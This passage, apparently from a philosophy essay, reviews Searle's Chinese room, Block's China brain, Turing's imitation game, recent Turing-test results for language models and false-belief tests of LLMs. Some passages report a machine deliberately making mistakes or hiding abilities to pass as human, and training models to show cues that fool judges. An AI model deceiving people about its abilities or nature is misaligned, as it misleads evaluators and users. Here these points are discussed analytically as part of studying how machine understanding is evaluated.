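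Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese. People pass him two more batches, with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and for handing certain symbols back. The people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and they call the symbols he hands back answers. He becomes so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. When they ask him about stories in English, he answers equally well and understands what he reads.

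His argument has four premises:

1. A program specifies operations on symbols by their shape alone, without regard to what they mean.
2. Someone who knows no Chinese could carry out any such program by hand and so produce the right Chinese answers.
3. That person would not understand Chinese.
4. A computer running the program has nothing relevant to understanding that this person lacks.

He concludes that running a program, even one far better than Schank's, is never enough by itself for understanding.

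We can support the third premise without mentioning the man's experience, although some people read the example as being about consciousness because we have to imagine how the symbols would look to him. If someone told him in a Chinese note that the building was on fire, he might hand back a suitable expression of alarm and then sit down to wait for the next note. He doesn't understand Chinese in the ordinary sense, because he can't use it to find out anything or to ask for anything he wants.

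The course notes *Searle: Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* give a more abstract version of the argument, without the room. It holds that programs are purely syntactic, meaning that they concern only the form of symbols, while minds have contents. Syntax is not sufficient for content, so programs are not sufficient for minds. The notes treat the claim that syntax is not sufficient for content as a logical truth, because one can interpret the same system of symbols in endless ways.

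This is true of a short string of symbols, but it becomes less plausible as the system grows. A codebreaker who finds a simple key that turns a long message into sensible English does not suppose that the message could equally well mean something unrelated. Putnam relied on the same idea when he imagined decoding brain waves. Searle could still reply that this shows only how an outsider can interpret the symbols, not whether they mean anything to the system that contains them.

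### The systems, robot and brain-simulator replies

The systems reply challenges the fourth premise. The man is only one part of the room, and he corresponds to a computer's processor. Its proponents say that the understanding belongs to the whole system, which includes the rules, the stored symbols and the notes he makes.

Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. Searle concludes that the system wouldn't understand any either, because it would be just a part of him. But a part can have properties that the whole lacks, as a man's heart is a pump although the man isn't. If the memorised program amounted to a second system within him, his sincere statement in English that he doesn't know Chinese would be evidence only about the system that speaks English.

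Searle also considers the possibility that there are two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. He says that the English system knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. His opponents deny this claim about the Chinese system, so he can't use it to refute them. He has a better point when he asks what reason there is to believe in the Chinese system, apart from the correct answers and the program. Whether those are enough to show understanding is the point in dispute. The systems reply shows a gap in Searle's argument but provides no evidence of its own that anything in the room understands Chinese.

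He further complains that the reply would count the stomach as a mind, since it too can be described as processing information and running programs. This seems unfair to his opponents. Once the interpretation of the room's output is fixed, the output makes sense as answers to a great many questions chosen only later. Anyone reading answers about hamburgers into the stomach's activity would have to keep adjusting the interpretation to make the answers come out right.

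Proponents of the robot reply object that the room's symbols have no connection with the things they stand for. They would put the computer in a robot with a television camera and working limbs, so that it could see hamburgers, eat them and talk about them. Searle first remarks that they have conceded his main point, that understanding requires more than a program. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and still only matches shapes.

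One reason for denying that the room understands is that it can only go from words to words. This reason doesn't apply to the robot, which can also go, in Sellars's terms, from perception to words and from words to action. If someone told it in Chinese that the building was on fire, it would leave. The man inside still knows nothing about fires, but presumably neither does any single part of a Chinese speaker's brain. So Searle's answer works only if one has already rejected the systems reply.

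Supporters of the brain-simulator reply to Searle imagine a program that copies the sequence of nerve-cell firings in a Chinese speaker's brain. They argue that if the program doesn't understand Chinese, the speaker can't either. Searle responds by replacing the man's paper with water pipes. For each symbol he receives, the man looks up which valves to open and close. Every connection corresponds to one in the speaker's brain, and the Chinese answers come out after the man has opened and closed all the right valves. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and that the man could imagine all the pipes in his head anyway.

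Searle thinks the program copies the formal pattern of the neuron firings but leaves out the brain's causal power to produce thought. He accepts that things other than brains could have this power. Martians might think with different chemistry, just as something other than chlorophyll might carry out photosynthesis. But he doesn't say which of the brain's properties provide the power, so we couldn't use his account to find out whether a given Martian had it. We can test for photosynthesis by measuring the sugar it produces, but Searle won't accept any amount of intelligent behaviour as a measure of thought once we know that a program explains it.

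### How Searle uses behaviour as evidence

Searle does accept behaviour as some evidence of thought. He also considers a robot whose behaviour is indistinguishable from a person's, with a computer in its skull that simulates a complete brain. He says that as long as we knew nothing more about it, we would find it "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit it with thought. If we then learned that a man inside was shuffling symbols by formal rules, he thinks we should stop doing so, because we would have another explanation of its behaviour.

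Searle contrasts this with dogs and apes. We credit them with mental states because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and because we can see that they are made of the same kind of stuff as we are, with eyes, a nose and skin. This combines inference to the best explanation with the argument from analogy, and it depends heavily on the analogy. A complete account of a dog's nerve cells would also explain its movements, but Searle would still credit the dog with mental states, because he thinks nerve cells produce thought.

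But a physical explanation of behaviour can be true together with an explanation that mentions thought. Someone's hand can move because certain muscles contracted and also because she wanted the salt. So we need a reason to treat the robot's program as an alternative to thought and the dog's nerve cells as its source. Searle's reason is that brains produce thought, as we know from our own case, and that a program could not. His claim about programs depends on the Chinese room argument. Anyone who doubts that argument has no reason to stop attributing thought to the robot merely because it runs a program, although it might be reasonable to stop if the program turned out to be a giant list of replies.

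One common reply to Searle, a parity argument, is that we know other people understand Chinese only from their behaviour, so we must say that a computer that behaves the same way understands it too. Searle answers briefly that his topic is what we attribute to people, not how we know that they have it. He is right that good evidence of understanding is not understanding itself. But the reply is more useful than he allows, because anyone who rejects the computer's behaviour as evidence must still explain why the same behaviour is good evidence in a stranger, and that explanation would have to appeal to the stranger's brain.

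### A nation that plays the part of a brain

Functionalists need to say more exactly what a causal role is, and they can do this with a machine table. Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), gives the example of a machine that sells a Coke for ten cents and takes five-cent and ten-cent coins. It has two states. In the first, a ten-cent coin produces a Coke, while a five-cent coin produces nothing and puts the machine into the second state. In the second, either coin produces a Coke and returns the machine to the first state, and a ten-cent coin also produces five cents change. The table specifies only these connections, so the two states might consist of anything that is connected in this way. A simple form of functionalism holds that a much longer table would describe your mind, and that each of your mental states is one of the states in it.

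Block imagines a body like yours whose head contains little men instead of a brain. Each man is responsible for one line of your table. When a certain card is on the wall and a certain light comes on, he presses a button and changes the card. In a slightly more realistic version, the government of China persuades its billion inhabitants to do the little men's jobs for an hour. They communicate by two-way radio with one another and with an artificial body, and satellites display the current state where everyone can see it.

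For that hour, the nation and the body together would have the same functional organisation as you. If you would respond to a pinprick by saying "Ouch" and looking for the pin, so would they. Speed might be a problem, since a billion people with radios would be slower than a brain. Block replies that we could meet intelligent creatures so slow that we could understand them only through time-lapse photography.

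Block says there is reason to doubt that the nation has any mental states, and especially that it feels anything. When we picture each citizen watching for a letter in the sky, it is hard to believe that there is also a pain. He acknowledges that such intuitions are unreliable, because a lump of grey tissue doesn't look capable of having pains either. But we know from our own case that brains can have pains, and we have no such knowledge about nations.

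The citizens' own minds are not what prevents the nation from having one. Block also imagines tiny people who fly spaceships the size of electrons and protons, and so imitate ordinary matter. If you lived for some years among things made of these ships, your body would gradually come to consist of them too. He thinks you would go on thinking and feeling pain, because your brain would work exactly as before.

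Whether the example has any bearing on thought depends on how much of your organisation the nation shares. If it shares only what common sense says about the mind, such as that pain makes people worry and worry wrinkles the brow, Block sees no good reason to credit it with any mental states. But he accepts that there would be good reason to credit it with beliefs and memories if every truth that scientific psychology will ever discover about you were also true of the nation. If remembering something turns out to be storing a sentence-like object and using it in certain ways, and one of the little men has stored the object, we may have reason to say that the system remembers.

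Felt experience is different, because a complete psychology of how information flows might leave it out. Block asks us to imagine twins who behave alike and have the same functional organisation, though one has worn colour-reversing lenses since birth. Perhaps grass looks to one as tomatoes look to the other. It is much harder to imagine two people with the same organisation but opposite beliefs, one thinking that the shop is open and the bank is shut and the other thinking the reverse, because it seems they would eventually walk to different buildings.

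So the nation is a serious objection to functionalism about pain but a weak one to functionalism about belief. If we are reluctant to say that the nation believes the shop is open, that may be because we imagine its citizens one at a time. The philosopher William Lycan made this point against Block by imagining himself the size of a molecule inside a living person's brain, where he would see particles bouncing about and no sign of a thought. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block admits that Lycan's example changes one's intuitions, though he thinks he can avoid the objection by having a single little man do all the work.

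In the same paper, Block describes a robot that contains a small person who speaks only Chinese and has a manual about your psychology. When someone asks the robot in English who its favourite philosopher is, the small person works out that you would make the sound "Heraclitus" and makes the robot say it. Block thinks the robot isn't thinking your thoughts, because its inner states don't have the same causes and effects as yours. He thinks some other systems made of people manipulating symbols would be intelligent. Searle disagrees, because he concludes that running a program is never enough on its own.

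### Applying the cases to language models

A language model produces text piece by piece, calculating each piece from the text before it using stored numbers that developers adjust during training. A model with ten trillion (10¹³) of these numbers would have far too few to store replies to 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, so it cannot be Block's lookup machine. For most long conversations, it must work out replies that nobody stored.

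A language model could still behave like a lookup machine on particular questions. If a riddle and its answer appear together on thousands of websites, the model may have memorised both, and it would then need no more understanding of the riddle than Block's tapes do. To test this, one could change the riddle so that the familiar answer is wrong. If the model gives the familiar answer anyway, it is probably relying on memory. A correct answer would be evidence that the model had not memorised it, but would not show how the model reached it.

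Block's more general point holds despite the arithmetic. If two systems could converse equally well when only one of them thinks, then we have reason to look at how a model produces its replies. His Martians show that a difference from human brains wouldn't settle whether the model thinks. To conclude that it doesn't, we would have to find that its processing was too poor in a relevant way. For example, we might find that its apparent belief that a shop was closed affected its answer to one question but not the plans it made next.

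Putnam's X-worlders suggest caution about the opposite mistake. A developer can train a model to say that it has no beliefs as easily as to say that it has them, so a model's denial is weak evidence either way. To be like an X-worlder, though, the model would need both an inner state that functioned as a belief and training that kept it from reporting that state. Silence is not evidence of such a state, so an investigator would need something like Putnam's decoded waves, and would have to check that the decoded states influenced what the model did.

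If Searle's Chinese room argument is right, no model can understand anything merely by running its program, however well it performs and whatever researchers find in its calculations. Giving it a camera and a robot's body wouldn't change this. Searle appeals to the physical powers of the brain. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) also denies that correct output is enough, but it appeals to shared human practice, which a model might or might not come to join.

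Searle's example is also less persuasive when one works out what the man would have to do. If producing one word took a trillion multiplications, and he did one every second without sleeping, each word would take him more than 30,000 years. This doesn't affect the logic of the argument, which requires only that he could do it in principle. But the argument also depends on our confidence that nothing in the whole process would understand Chinese. We get that confidence by picturing a man with a rulebook and some slips of paper, and it may not be reliable for such a different process.

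The nation poses a different problem for people who want to credit models with thought. The case for saying it has beliefs is strong because it copies your inner organisation. Developers train language models on what people have written, which is closer to copying their outputs. A model might have developed states that play the same roles as some human beliefs, because that is a good way to predict what people will write, or it might predict the text in some other way. A functionalist has to find out which. If only some of the roles are there, the model may have a few kinds of belief and lack others.

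Block also warns that when the nation's artificial body screams, the best explanation is that somebody designed it to behave as we do, not that it is in pain. The same goes for a language model that writes that it is lonely, because its training on human writing would make that sentence likely whether or not it felt anything.

The warning is less damaging to claims about thought. An actor who learned arithmetic to play an accountant convincingly would also be able to add new figures correctly. Someone can imitate a scream without feeling pain, but imitating correct answers to new and varied problems may require the ability to work them out. Because a model learns by imitation, we have good reason to distrust its statements about its feelings, and reason to test its reasoning on problems whose answers it could not have copied.

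## Language models in Turing's conversation test

Ned Block used his lookup machine to argue that something could converse sensibly without thinking. He was responding to the British mathematician Alan Turing, who proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that we judge machines by whether people can tell them from human beings in conversation. Language models have now passed several versions of this test, and people disagree about what that proves.

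### The imitation game

Turing starts with a three-person game in which an interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman in another room and must work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator will guess wrong as often as before. He proposes this question as a replacement for "Can machines think?", which he calls "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

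The typing hides voices and appearance, which Turing considers irrelevant to intellectual ability, but the interrogator can ask about almost anything. In Turing's examples, the witness declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, solves a small chess problem, and takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764. It answers 105,621, but the correct total is 105,721. Turing doesn't mention the error, but he says later that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because its accuracy would give it away. So a machine may have to hide some of its abilities to pass.

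Turing also considers the objection that a machine might fail the test because it thinks very differently from us. He calls this objection "a very strong one", but says that it need not trouble us if a machine passes. Failing the test therefore proves little about whether a machine can think. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that Turing also never claimed that a machine indistinguishable from a human must, as a matter of logic, be thinking.

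Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of a correct identification after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that this forecast, which people often take for the pass mark, was separate from the test's criterion. The criterion compares the machine with the man and sets no time limit.

### The polite convention and the oral examination

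In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Turing replied that, by this standard, we would have to be a machine to be sure that it thinks, just as we would have to be another person to be sure that they think. Instead of arguing about this for ever, he wrote, people usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

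This is a parity argument, and like the one used against Searle, it leaves out the other evidence we have about people, such as their brains and what they do when they aren't talking. Someone who relies on this evidence can doubt that the machine thinks without doubting that other people do.

Turing's comparison with an oral examination is more convincing. Examiners already use something like his game to find out whether a student understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". He imagines an examiner asking a machine whether "a spring day" would do as well as the summer's day in its sonnet, to which someone is compared. The machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine says nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day and that Dickens's Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind the comparison.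 The machine replies that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas.

Each question depends on the previous answer, so a machine that contained only a recording of somebody reading the sonnet would soon fail. The examiner is testing whether the machine understands the line, not whether it feels anything about summer. Turing admits that there is some mystery about consciousness.

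Turing thought the best way to build such a machine might be to make a simple "child machine" and teach it. It might have no legs or eyes, but he didn't think this mattered much. His example was Helen Keller, the American writer who lost her sight and hearing in infancy and learned language from a teacher who spelled words into her hand. He took her case to show that education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means. Keller did learn without sight and hearing, but she could touch, smell and taste the things whose names she was learning, so her case doesn't show whether a pupil could learn what words mean from messages alone.

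### An early reply

W. Mays, who like Turing worked at the University of Manchester, soon replied in the journal *Philosophy* with *Can Machines Think?*. He rejected the choice between accepting the game and doubting that anyone else has a mind, arguing that we can be directly aware of our own thoughts and still know other people's indirectly. He took Jefferson to be making a claim about what causes poems. Even if thoughts and feelings cause people to write sonnets, a sonnet might have some other cause, such as a bank of relays or a regiment of monkeys with typewriters.

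Mays holds that how a machine does something matters, not what it does. A man who picks the Derby winner by sticking a pin in a newspaper exercises no judgement about horses. But if a man picked ten winners in a row from fields of 20 horses, we could rule out the pin, because it would succeed only about once in ten trillion attempts. He might still know nothing about horses if a friend who had fixed the races was giving him the names. A long run of correct answers therefore rules out luck, but it doesn't show where the answers came from.

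Mays thought a machine's replies came from people. He quotes the physicist Douglas Hartree, who held that the designer and operator of a computer have to do all the thinking beforehand. This fairly describes Block's lookup machine, but not the machine Turing hoped to build, whose teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it. Nobody writes a language model's replies in advance either. Mays could answer that the thinking was done by the millions of people whose writing developers used to train the model. But a student also learns from other people's writing, and we don't usually say that those writers do the student's thinking.

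Mays also held that the connection between mind and behaviour is only probable, which still allows a good performance in the game to count as evidence of a mind.

### From ELIZA to GPT-4.5

In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that matched patterns in what people typed and turned their own words into questions. Capraro (2026), in *LLMorphism*, recalls that users credited it with understanding and empathy. People still call this tendency the ELIZA effect. ELIZA could not give anything resembling an opinion about a sonnet, so users must have read most of that understanding into its replies.

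Tests of language models began with simpler versions of Turing's game, in which the judge talks to one partner at a time. *Who are you?* describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a model. They identified their partner correctly in 68 per cent of games overall, but in only 60 per cent when the partner was a model. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) gave judges five minutes. The judges identified OpenAI's GPT-4 as human in 54 per cent of conversations, ELIZA in 22 per cent and real people in only 67 per cent.

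The same researchers then ran a test closer to Turing's and first released the results in 2025. Just under 300 people took part, some students and others recruited online. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a model at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the human. If judges can't tell the difference, they should pick each model as the human about half the time.

The researchers told some of the models to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. With this persona, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent of its games and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B won 56 per cent, according to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*. Newswav's *AI can finally pass the Turing test better than a human* reports that GPT-4.5 won 36 per cent without the persona. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, also played without a persona and won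 21 per cent, slightly less than ELIZA's 23 per cent. In the journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), three systems reached at least 50 per cent with suitable instructions.

These results are poor evidence about understanding. GPT-4o, unlike ELIZA, can explain a poem, but the two did about equally badly, presumably because GPT-4o's helpful manner showed the judges that it was a machine. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate, but a page of instructions can hardly have doubled the model's understanding. According to the Newswav report, the researchers think the persona worked partly by leading the models to make mistakes as people do, much as Turing had predicted. The 73 per cent success rate is also odd, because a machine exactly like a person would win only half the time. The judges must have been relying on misleading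 signs to choose the model over real people so often.

This is partly because most judges made small talk, asking the witnesses about their day or their personal lives. Judges did better when they said something strange or tried to get the model to abandon its instructions, but few did so. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) discusses an earlier test in which judges most often gave linguistic style as the reason for their decision, followed by social and emotional traits. Few of them asked the kind of questions that Turing imagined about the sonnet.

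The models followed the persona, which is some evidence of ability. The instructions described a kind of person, and the models turned that description into suitable replies to strangers whose remarks nobody could have listed beforehand. But Benjamin Bergen, one of the researchers, told reporters that the models can appear human-like but may be less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like".

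### The tests of 2026

*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a test in Finnish, where the researchers had expected imitation to be harder than in English. Judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. This met the pass mark the researchers had set in advance. But with so few games, judges who could identify the model 60 per cent of the time would still get 17 or fewer of the 33 decided games right about one time in five.

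Speech seems to be harder to imitate than typing. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people who judged spoken dialogues were right about 73 per cent of the time. Nine AI models used as judges in the same study averaged only 45 per cent, and some of them classified most of the dialogues as conversations between humans. This suggests that being able to produce human-like talk doesn't make a model able to recognise it.

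The largest of the recent studies, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026), covers more than conversation. The researchers collected responses from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks, such as writing captions, associating words and estimating colours. They then ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. They found that AI systems are getting closer to people but have not fully caught up.

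*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) lists the common criticisms of Turing's test: it is hard to standardise, clever tactics can defeat it, and it is a weak measure of general intelligence. *Identity from the Outside* adds that models have so far passed in text conversations of a few minutes with strangers who were not chosen for their skill at catching machines. Judges who know language models well detect them more often, so a pass may depend as much on the judge as on the model.

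Longer games with expert judges would address most of these complaints, but not the suspicion that a language model gives humanlike answers because of how its developers trained it.

### Evidence from a trained imitator

A language model learns from human text what somebody who understands a question is likely to say. The people who later rate its answers tend to prefer replies that seem to show understanding. A model trained this way might well produce such replies whether or not it understood anything.

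To find out whether an animal feels pain, a scientist may look at whether it tends an injury or gives up something it wants in order to avoid being hurt again. A crab that does these things hasn't learned them from human descriptions of pain. A language model has had access to a vast number of such descriptions, so its talk of pain might only reflect them. The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews, writing about sentience (the capacity to have feelings such as pain), call this the gaming problem. It can arise even if no person or machine intends to deceive.

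Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober make a related argument about consciousness, based on mimicry in nature. A hoverfly has a wasp's stripes but no sting. The stripes help it because birds avoid wasps, and once we know this, we can't infer from the stripes that it has a sting. Similarly, if a robot has certain features because someone designed it to resemble conscious people, those features alone don't justify believing that it is conscious. Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that we would need other evidence, but they don't rule out conscious robots.

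They also hold that if we met aliens who behaved in sophisticated ways, we should assume by default that the aliens were conscious, since nobody had made them resemble us. They therefore reject the parity argument as it applies to aliens and robots, because the same behaviour can justify different conclusions when it has different explanations.

The odds formula can be applied to understanding. Suppose an observer sends the message "Ice left in hot sun all day. What is there now?" and receives the answer "Water." In one case the answer comes from an alien who has learned a few hundred of our words but has never seen a human conversation, and in the other it comes from a model trained on billions of sentences. Let *U* be the hypothesis that the source understood the message, and let *B* be the answer. To isolate the effect of the answer, *U* starts with a probability of 10 per cent, or odds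 of 1 to 9, in both cases. This number and the others used here are invented.

| Source | P(B given U) | P(B given not-U) | Likelihood ratio | Probability of U afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 0.6 | 0.002 | 300 | 97 per cent |
| Trained model | 0.95 | 0.8 | about 1.2 | 12 per cent |

An alien who didn't understand would have hundreds of words to choose from and would hardly ever say "water". A model that didn't understand might still produce it, because "ice", "sun" and "water" occur together so often in its training text. The answer "water" therefore multiplies the odds that the alien understands by 300, but raises the odds that the model understands by only about a fifth.

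However, the training makes only some answers weak evidence. Suppose the observer now writes that the day was on a planet where the temperature never rises above 40 degrees below freezing, even in sunshine, and the model answers "Still ice." If a model that understood would say this with probability 0.8, and one that relied on familiar word patterns with probability 0.1, the ratio is 8, and the probability of understanding rises from 12 to about 51 per cent. Passing a test full of small talk is weak evidence, like the answer to the first question, because the training text contains more small talk than anything else.

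Anyone who knows which signs the judges rely on can train a model to show them, which makes those signs even less informative. *HAL* (2026), a paper on training models to seem more human, uses the transcripts that Jones and Bergen released. A model compared pairs of conversations, tried to identify the human in each pair, and listed the features that helped it decide. The researchers reduced 2,735 of these reasons to a set of characteristics. A developer could then reward a model for showing these characteristics, and the model might fool more judges without understanding anything new.

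### How far the argument applies to understanding

The arguments by Birch and Andrews and by Schwitzgebel and Pober are somewhat weaker when applied to understanding. An actor can scream without being in pain, but an actor who learns arithmetic to play an accountant really can add. If a machine answered all our questions correctly, it would be odd to call all its successes surface resemblances.

A judge who asks about somebody's weekend tests only whether the model can sound like a person, while one who asks for the solution to an unfamiliar problem tests for an ability that the model must have in order to pass. The first judge is like a bird that avoids a hoverfly because it has stripes like a wasp's. If every bird insisted on being stung before it gave up, a hoverfly would need a sting to deceive them.

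Turing's sum is an example. There are 90,000 five-digit numbers, which make 8.1 billion ordered pairs to add. A model might remember some of the answers from its training text, but if it is nearly always right about sums chosen at random, it must have some method of adding. Its developers trained it only to predict text, and learning to add helped it predict some texts better. It could have learned for the same reason to work out where a character in a story is, or what follows from a rule that someone has just made up.

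But a pocket calculator can also add, and nobody thinks it understands numbers. Understanding addition requires connecting the method with other abilities, such as recognising that adding gives the total of two piles of coins, noticing when a total is absurdly large, and explaining that pouring one glass of water into another doesn't leave two glasses of water. Convincingly imitating a person with these abilities takes much more than imitating a calculator, but it may take less ability than the person has, because an imitator needs only as much ability as the judges test.

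Another reply is that children also learn by imitation, like Sellars's child who says "orange" for applause. Turing asked who could be sure that his own original work "was not simply the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". Capraro thinks it a mistake to infer that people work like language models because the two produce similar language, but accepts that people also predict, imitate and recombine what they have learned. Ildefonso first imitated signs and later came to understand them. So learning by imitation doesn't by itself show that a model lacks understanding.

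The reply removes an objection to crediting models with understanding, but it isn't evidence that they understand anything. When a two-year-old says "all gone", a parent can also see whether she is looking at an empty bowl and whether she stops reaching into it, which helps the parent judge how much of her speech is copying. A judge in Turing's game sees only words, which the model's developers trained it to imitate.

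The rewards may also matter less than people suppose. Turing pointed out that if a teacher could communicate only by reward and punishment, the amount of information reaching the pupil would be roughly limited to the number of rewards and punishments given. Most of what a language model can do therefore probably comes from the text, and the ratings mainly affect which of its abilities and manners users see. A model could learn from the ratings to sound sure of itself or to apologise warmly, but it is much less likely to have learned from them alone how to answer a new question about ice on a cold planet.

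## Language models on false-belief tests, and what their inner workings show

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, which almost certainly includes descriptions of the false-belief test. Psychologists have published versions of the story since 1983, usually with the correct answer. A model may therefore answer correctly by drawing on this text, which cannot explain the correct answer of a five-year-old who has read none of it. Researchers have responded by changing the test and, more recently, by examining the calculations behind a model's answers.

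### The dispute of 2023 and 2024

In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 answered 93 per cent of his false-belief questions correctly. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) compares this with the level of a nine-year-old.

Tomer Ullman, another psychologist, soon made small changes to the stories. In one standard version, someone finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that is full of popcorn. She can't see inside, so she believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains that he found many cases in which GPT-3.5 passed the original test but failed to recognise that her belief was different in the new version.

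Like the blinders that Oskar Pfungst put on Clever Hans, Ullman's change removes what the usual answer depends on but leaves everything that a reader who understands the story needs. A system that only matched the story to similar ones would pass the original test and fail the version with the transparent bag, as GPT-3.5 did. This doesn't prove that GPT-3.5 had no grasp of belief, but it makes the model's 93 per cent score weak evidence that it had one.

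In a 2024 paper, Kosinski used 40 new tasks, written by a research assistant who didn't know what Kosinski expected to find. According to Ackerman's *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026), GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of them. Kosinski argued that the ability may have emerged as a by-product of improving language skills. *Understanding Large Language Models* puts GPT-4's result at about the level of a six-year-old. These tasks differed from the earlier ones, so the lower figure doesn't mean that GPT-4 was worse than GPT-3.5.

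Using new stories prevents a model from repeating a memorised answer, but the model may still match the story to a familiar type. Someone who has seen a hundred puzzles in which a hidden object is moved can guess the answer to the next one without considering what the character believes.

Also in 2024, James Strachan and colleagues gave people and models a wider set of tests, covering false beliefs, indirect requests, irony and faux pas (remarks that the speaker does not realise are hurtful or embarrassing). GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs. According to *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026), faux pas was the only test on which Meta's LLaMA2 did better than people. This is odd, because LLaMA2 is a weaker model than GPT-4 and the faux pas test is one of the subtler ones. A tendency to give one kind of answer might explain the result better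 than an ability to recognise faux pas.

### Newer models and altered stories

In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude, DeepSeek's R1 and xAI's Grok-3-mini. These newer models are reasoning models, trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. The researchers also tested Claude with this feature switched off.

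All the models passed the standard test. All but Grok-3-mini also got full marks on the harder version, which concerns what one character thinks another believes. But some of them wrote remarks such as "this is a classic example of a false belief test" while working out the answer. Ullman's examples had been online since 2023, so the researchers wrote 14 new stories based on the same kinds of change.

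The models did far better than GPT-3.5 had, but they still did badly on two kinds of altered story. In two stories the container was transparent, and in two others the object was on top of something instead of inside it. Claude, R1 and Grok-3-mini scored zero on all four. GPT-5 got half marks on the transparent-container stories and zero on the other two.

In one of these stories, a boy called Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves the flower to a suitcase. When Adu comes back, he can see the flower as soon as he looks towards it. In its summary of its reasoning, Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest.

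De Haan and colleagues suggest that readers have to picture the scene to notice that the flower is in plain sight, and that this is hard for a system that works from text. Claude's remark supports a simpler explanation, that it recognised the type of story and gave the usual answer. Adding the sentence "Adu sees the flower as he comes in" could test this. The extra sentence should remove any difficulty in picturing the scene, so if a model still answered "on the chest", the simpler explanation would be the better one.

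The story is also an imperfect test, because a person might reasonably say that Adu would start towards the chest before he noticed the flower. The researchers didn't give the new stories to people, so we don't know how many would have given the answer scored as correct.

Stronger evidence of such a habit comes from scores in a 2025 study by Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues, which de Haan and colleagues cite. Some of the questions were about characters whose beliefs were true.

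| Model | Correct when the belief was false | Correct when the belief was true |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5 per cent | 80.5 per cent |
| o1-preview | 100 per cent | 36 per cent |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 per cent | 28.5 per cent |

OpenAI's o1-preview answered every false-belief question correctly but got 64 per cent of the true-belief questions wrong, presumably by treating the character as mistaken when she wasn't. If so, it gave the "mistaken" answer with probability 1 when the character was mistaken and 0.64 when she was not. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.64, or about 1.6, so that answer is very weak evidence that the character is mistaken.

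All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But the results show that the failure with transparent containers persisted well after GPT-3.5, and that a high score on false-belief questions means little unless the model is also tested on matching questions about true beliefs.

### A larger sample of smaller models

Outsiders usually can't check what a company used to train its models, so Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, used 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In their main analysis, they gave each model 192 short passages that ended with words such as "John believes the book is in the" and compared the probabilities it assigned to "box" and "basket", rather than asking it questions. In half the passages, John had been present when somebody moved the book.

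For 14 of the 41 models, the probabilities changed reliably depending on whether John had been there, always in the right direction. The best models were right 74.5 per cent of the time and the average was 56.4 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Larger models tended to do better, but all of these were small by commercial standards, so the scores are weak evidence of what the largest models can do. The researchers had first used the passages in 2023, so some of the models may have been trained on them.

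The 613 people who took the same test averaged 82.7 per cent, so about one adult in six failed on a story that most children over five can follow. Presumably most of them read carelessly, and nobody would conclude that they lack the concept of belief. We should allow for similar slips when a model fails.

The study also used models to learn about people. Both people and models were more likely to complete the passage as if John were mistaken when it used "thinks" than when it used "looks". This difference was no larger in people than in the models, so people could have picked up the bias from patterns in language. Whether John saw the book being moved had a much larger effect, and this effect was stronger in people than in any of the models. This suggests that word patterns of the kind these models had learned are not enough to explain the effect in people.

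### Acting on another player's belief

Understanding a belief should also help someone decide what to do, and Ackerman designed a text game to test this. The model and a teammate, B, play against two opponents. The model reads that people enter and leave a room and move objects between a bag, a box and a basket, and that one player will then have to name what is in one of the containers. A correct answer wins that player's team a point. Before that player answers, the model can tell someone something or ask someone a question, either of which loses half a point, or it can pass.

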